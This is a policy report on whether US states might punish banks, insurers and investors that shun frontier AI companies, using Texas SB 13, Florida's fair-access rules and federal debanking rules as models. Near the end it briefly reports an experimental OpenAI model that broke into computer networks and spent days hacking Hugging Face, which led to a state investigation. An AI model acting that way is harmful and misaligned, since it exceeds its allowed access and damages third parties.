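No state seems to have passed a law that punishes firms for shunning AI companies in particular, and few firms have yet given legislators a reason to want one. But a legislator could quickly adapt the language of Texas's SB 13, and Florida's rules for banks may already protect AI companies without mentioning them.

### How much exclusion exists now

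Insurers have gone furthest. Most businesses buy general liability insurance in case someone sues them over an injury or damage, and some of these policies no longer cover claims that involve generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). That is still a small part of the American market, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't address AI.

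These exclusions have little to do with stigma. They affect a builder who uses a chatbot to check a plan, but don't directly affect the company that made the chatbot. Insurers also still disagree about how broad the exclusions should be. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

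Refusals to work for frontier AI companies look much more like a delegitimization campaign. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI companies' systems, and explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a similar warning. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that important staff remaining at the company publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

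On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told safety-minded employees that it was time to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio's open letter (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, acknowledged real reasons to stay, such as access to information that outsiders don't have. It also suggested working for Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. Only a few people have resigned publicly from companies with thousands of employees, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, so even a few departures could matter. Anti-boycott laws could not prevent these departures because they apply to companies, and people may choose where to work.

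Consumer boycotts have mostly targeted one company at a time. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over Greg Brockman's political donations. Someone who switches their subscription from ChatGPT to a competitor punishes OpenAI but still does business with the AI industry.

No large pension fund or endowment seems to have ruled out investing in frontier AI companies as a class, and no major university seems to have a policy of refusing their money. The closest cases are objections to particular contracts. In 2024, for example, the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir, a data analysis company, over Palantir's work for Israel.

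### Whether fair-access rules already protect AI companies

Fair-access laws forbid banks from refusing lawful customers for reasons other than measurable financial risk. Florida, Tennessee and Idaho had passed such laws by January 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Their sponsors were mostly thinking of oil producers, gun makers and conservative groups, but some of the wording is general enough to cover AI companies.

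Florida Statutes' *Unsafe and unsound practices* (2024) is the clearest example. It forbids a financial institution to deny service because of a customer's business sector unless the institution applies a "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based standard". A bank could legally refuse to lend to a frontier AI company because the company has too much debt. But if the bank refused because its directors believe the company's research could kill everyone, it would probably be breaking the law, since they would struggle to express that belief as a measure of credit risk.

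Florida's banks must declare each year, under penalty of perjury, that they comply with the state's anti-ESG law. A customer has 30 days to complain, and the state then has to investigate. Only existing customers can complain, so an AI company refused its first loan might have to persuade the state to act on its own initiative.

Idaho's *Transparency in Financial Services Act* is narrower, applying only to banks with more than $100 billion in assets and to the largest payment companies. The only industries it names for protection are fossil fuels, firearms and knives, but it also protects customers who decline to adopt targets for greenhouse gas emissions. A big bank could therefore break the law by dropping an AI company for refusing to set an emissions target for its data centers, but probably not by dropping one for fear that AI might escape human control.

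The federal rules apply to more industries but restrain banks less. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14331* (White House, 2025), which objected to banks restricting customers over their beliefs or "lawful business activities". The law firm Covington (2025) thought the order's definition of improper "debanking" should exclude decisions based on risk. AI development is lawful, so the definition could cover a politically motivated refusal to serve an AI company, though a bank might argue that refusing out of fear of catastrophe isn't political.

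The order relies on regulators' existing powers, which may not be enough. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against debanking but could reach the limits of its authority.

Two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a rule that took effect in June 2026. It binds the agencies, not the banks (Federal Register, 2026). The agencies' examiners may no longer press a bank to drop a customer solely because its business is "politically disfavored but lawful" and might hurt the bank's reputation. The agencies argued that their staff couldn't predict public reactions, and that past criticisms of banks over reputation had not helped predict which banks would fail. The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits on itself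 in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

Under the rule, campaigners against AI companies can't expect an examiner to warn a bank that lending to these companies will damage its reputation. The bank may still reach that conclusion on its own, at least under federal rules.

It could lose some of this freedom too. In October the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks it supervises had adopted policies that might have denied people service over their beliefs or lawful business. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists the restricted sectors, which include coal, oil and gas, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets, but not AI. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the agency wasn't forcing banks to serve every customer, but he doubted that their own reforms would be enough and promised to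 consider further changes. If he proposed a general ban on refusing lawful businesses, AI companies would benefit without having to lobby for it.

### SB 13 with "frontier AI" in place of fossil fuels

A fair-access rule protects an AI company as a customer. An energy-boycott law goes further because the state withholds its own business from firms that boycott energy companies. The table shows how SB 13's definition of a boycott would read if a legislator substituted frontier AI for energy. Albright quoted the original definition in full when he struck the law down.

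| Part of the definition | SB 13 | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Refusing to deal, ending business, or any action meant to penalize a company or limit business with it | The same |
| Protected business | Producing, using, transporting or selling fossil fuel energy | Developing, training, using or selling frontier AI models |
| Condition | The company has not pledged to exceed environmental law | The company has not pledged to exceed AI safety law |
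| Further protection | Firms that do business with such a company | The same |
| Exception | An ordinary business purpose | The same |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and some of their promises go beyond what American law requires. Read literally, the condition about pledges in the AI version would backfire, because it would leave these developers unprotected and protect one that had promised nothing. A careful legislator would delete the condition, but ALEC copied it from Texas into its draft with the rest of the definition.

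The word "using" would extend protection to a dentist who answers patients with a chatbot, and to the dentist's suppliers. To avoid this, the legislator could limit the definition to companies that train very large models, perhaps with a computing threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

Texas may already protect AI companies from some kinds of exclusion. SB 13 covers companies that use fossil fuel energy, so a developer with gas-powered data centers could arguably count as an "energy company". The state's Israel law covers refusing to deal with a company because it does business in Israel, so an asset manager that followed Storebrand's example could be at risk. A firm that shuns an AI company over its emissions or its Israeli contracts could therefore face more legal risk in Texas than one that objects to the danger of the technology.

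The AI version of SB 13 would probably not apply to a pension fund that sells its AI shares, because SB 13's definition of a company covers only for-profit businesses. Legislators who objected to a public fund's decision would do better with a financial-factors rule, which governs the fund directly.

A private asset manager that sold the same shares would face more risk. It could argue that selling some shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, to another investor was not a refusal to deal with Alphabet. The state would then have to rely on the words "any action", which Albright found overbroad and vague. Officials might also count how many AI-free funds the manager offered, as the Texas comptroller did with funds that excluded oil and gas.

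An insurer that excluded AI claims from ordinary business policies would be fairly safe from punishment, because it would be avoiding losses it couldn't estimate and treating a construction firm and an AI company alike. Refusing to insure any frontier AI company would be harder to defend, particularly if the insurer had also joined a public campaign against the industry. Insurers need a long claims history to set a price, so the lack of one would still be a respectable business reason to refuse.

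Firms would need to take more care in Tennessee. Its fair-access law covers insurers as well as large banks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2024), so an insurer there might have to justify refusing to cover an AI company even if it did no business with the state government.

A university that turned down an AI company's research grant would fit the definition of a boycott best. It would be refusing to deal with the company because of its business, perhaps with no commercial reason. But a university is not a publicly traded financial firm and usually not a for-profit business, so an AI version of SB 13 wouldn't penalize it. A legislature would need some other form of pressure, such as a condition on state funding, much as Congress used federal money to get military recruiters into law schools.

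### Whether legislators would want such a law

The three conditions for a countermovement were all present when Texas passed SB 13 in 2021. For AI they are present only in part.

Exclusion poses little threat to AI companies. Large banks had already restricted some coal and Arctic lending before Texas passed its anti-boycott law, but no comparable group of banks has refused to finance AI. Local opposition to data centers is a much more visible threat, but an anti-boycott law wouldn't stop a county from refusing a building permit, because it applies to companies that turn away customers. Laws that preempt local restrictions or establish a right to compute would be more useful to the industry.

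Regional interests are also less favorable. Many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California (AM 920 The Answer, *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules*), and that state has passed AI safety rules instead of defending the industry from its critics. Data centers are spread more widely, and a few places, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, depend heavily on their taxes. But a finished data center employs few people, and much of the tax it pays goes to the county rather than the state. West Virginia's legislators, by contrast, were defending an industry that supplied 13% of the state's general revenue.

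Texas is the most plausible exception because it has large data centers and gas producers that hope to power them. If campaigners persuaded banks to stop financing those projects, oil and gas companies might object as loudly as the AI companies. But Sarah Eckhardt, the Democrat who will soon run the state's restricted list, may have little interest in adding to it.

AI companies might not want the law either. Banks and insurers buy a lot of software, so an AI company that asked a state to punish them would antagonize its own customers, whereas a coal producer has much less to lose.

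The AI industry has allies, but they are less dependable than those of oil and gas. Alabama passed an anti-boycott contracting law in 2023, and according to a comparison published by LegiPlex, one version of the bill let the attorney general investigate violations. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has instead been investigating an AI company. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it immediately stop the tests that led to the hack until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

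Marshall then issued a subpoena on August 24. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he wants to know whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws by failing to make its products safe. He called the incident an "AI lab leak" that had shown people's worst fears about AI were "not just theoretical". He seems very unlikely to tell a bank that it has no legitimate reason to avoid OpenAI.

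It's still possible that states would punish firms for shunning AI companies. Marshall also said that states should protect consumers while fostering innovation and American competitiveness. An official can investigate a company's conduct and still think that voters, not banks, should decide whether the industry may operate. Some states made a similar distinction with tobacco in the 1990s, when they sued the manufacturers while their laws barred employers from refusing to hire smokers.

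Legislators would also have to consider that voters in both parties worry about AI. Poynter (2025) reported that hundreds of state leaders criticized the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as did some House members who had voted for the bill containing it.

The federal government has itself tried to exclude an AI company, which complicates the question. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its systems for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After a dispute over those terms, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk. The label effectively kept Anthropic out of some military contracts and subcontracts until a judge temporarily blocked it.

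A defense contractor that dropped Anthropic to keep its military work would have an ordinary business purpose, so the rewritten SB 13 wouldn't necessarily punish it. The dispute matters more because it suggests that a politician who wants to help AI companies may favor one and be happy to see another shunned, whereas Republican officials in oil states seldom had to choose between oil companies.

All this makes a law that protects AI companies by name unlikely in the next year or two. General fair-access laws are much more likely to pass, because their supporters don't have to defend AI. The outlook could change quickly if several large banks announced together that they would no longer lend to frontier AI companies. That would create the missing threat and let politicians complain about powerful banks without having to praise AI.

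### Early signs

No bill to punish boycotts of AI companies had attracted public attention by early December 2026. The better-known state measures on AI contracts mostly restrict suppliers. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1184* (2026) would bar public bodies from buying AI from companies that foreign adversaries own or control. That might help American developers by removing Chinese competitors, but it would not penalize a bank for avoiding those developers. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state government to consider harm from AI in its contract rules.

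The most direct sign that states would punish firms for shunning AI companies would be an amendment adding AI or data centers to an existing list of protected industries, such as the one in the Heritage Foundation's *Eliminate Economic Boycotts Act*. Utah's Senate Bill 97 already extended the approach Texas had used for fossil fuels and firearms to timber, mining and agriculture, The Bond Buyer reported.

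AI companies could also start to say they are being debanked. Columbia Law School's *State Anti-ESG Movement Evolves to Target Investor Access* (2025) explains that promoters of anti-ESG bills increasingly present them as civil rights measures against discriminatory banks. Testimony for such a bill from an AI company or one of its investors would be good evidence that the industry had begun to see exclusion as a threat. Marc Andreessen, a major funder of Leading the Future, has already said that banks closed the accounts of about 30 technology founders, though he was talking mostly about cryptocurrency.

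Federal regulators could add AI to the sectors that they accuse banks of mistreating. Digital assets are a useful precedent because they are also a new technology with well-funded political committees. But cryptocurrency companies could point to banks that had turned them away, and frontier AI companies would need to find similar cases before they could make the same complaint.

The earliest sign of a state response might be a letter rather than a bill. A state treasurer could write to banks and ask whether they have a policy against lending to AI companies, as Texas's comptroller did with oil and gas. A bank considering such a policy would probably drop it or stop talking about it, and outsiders might never learn that the letter had worked.
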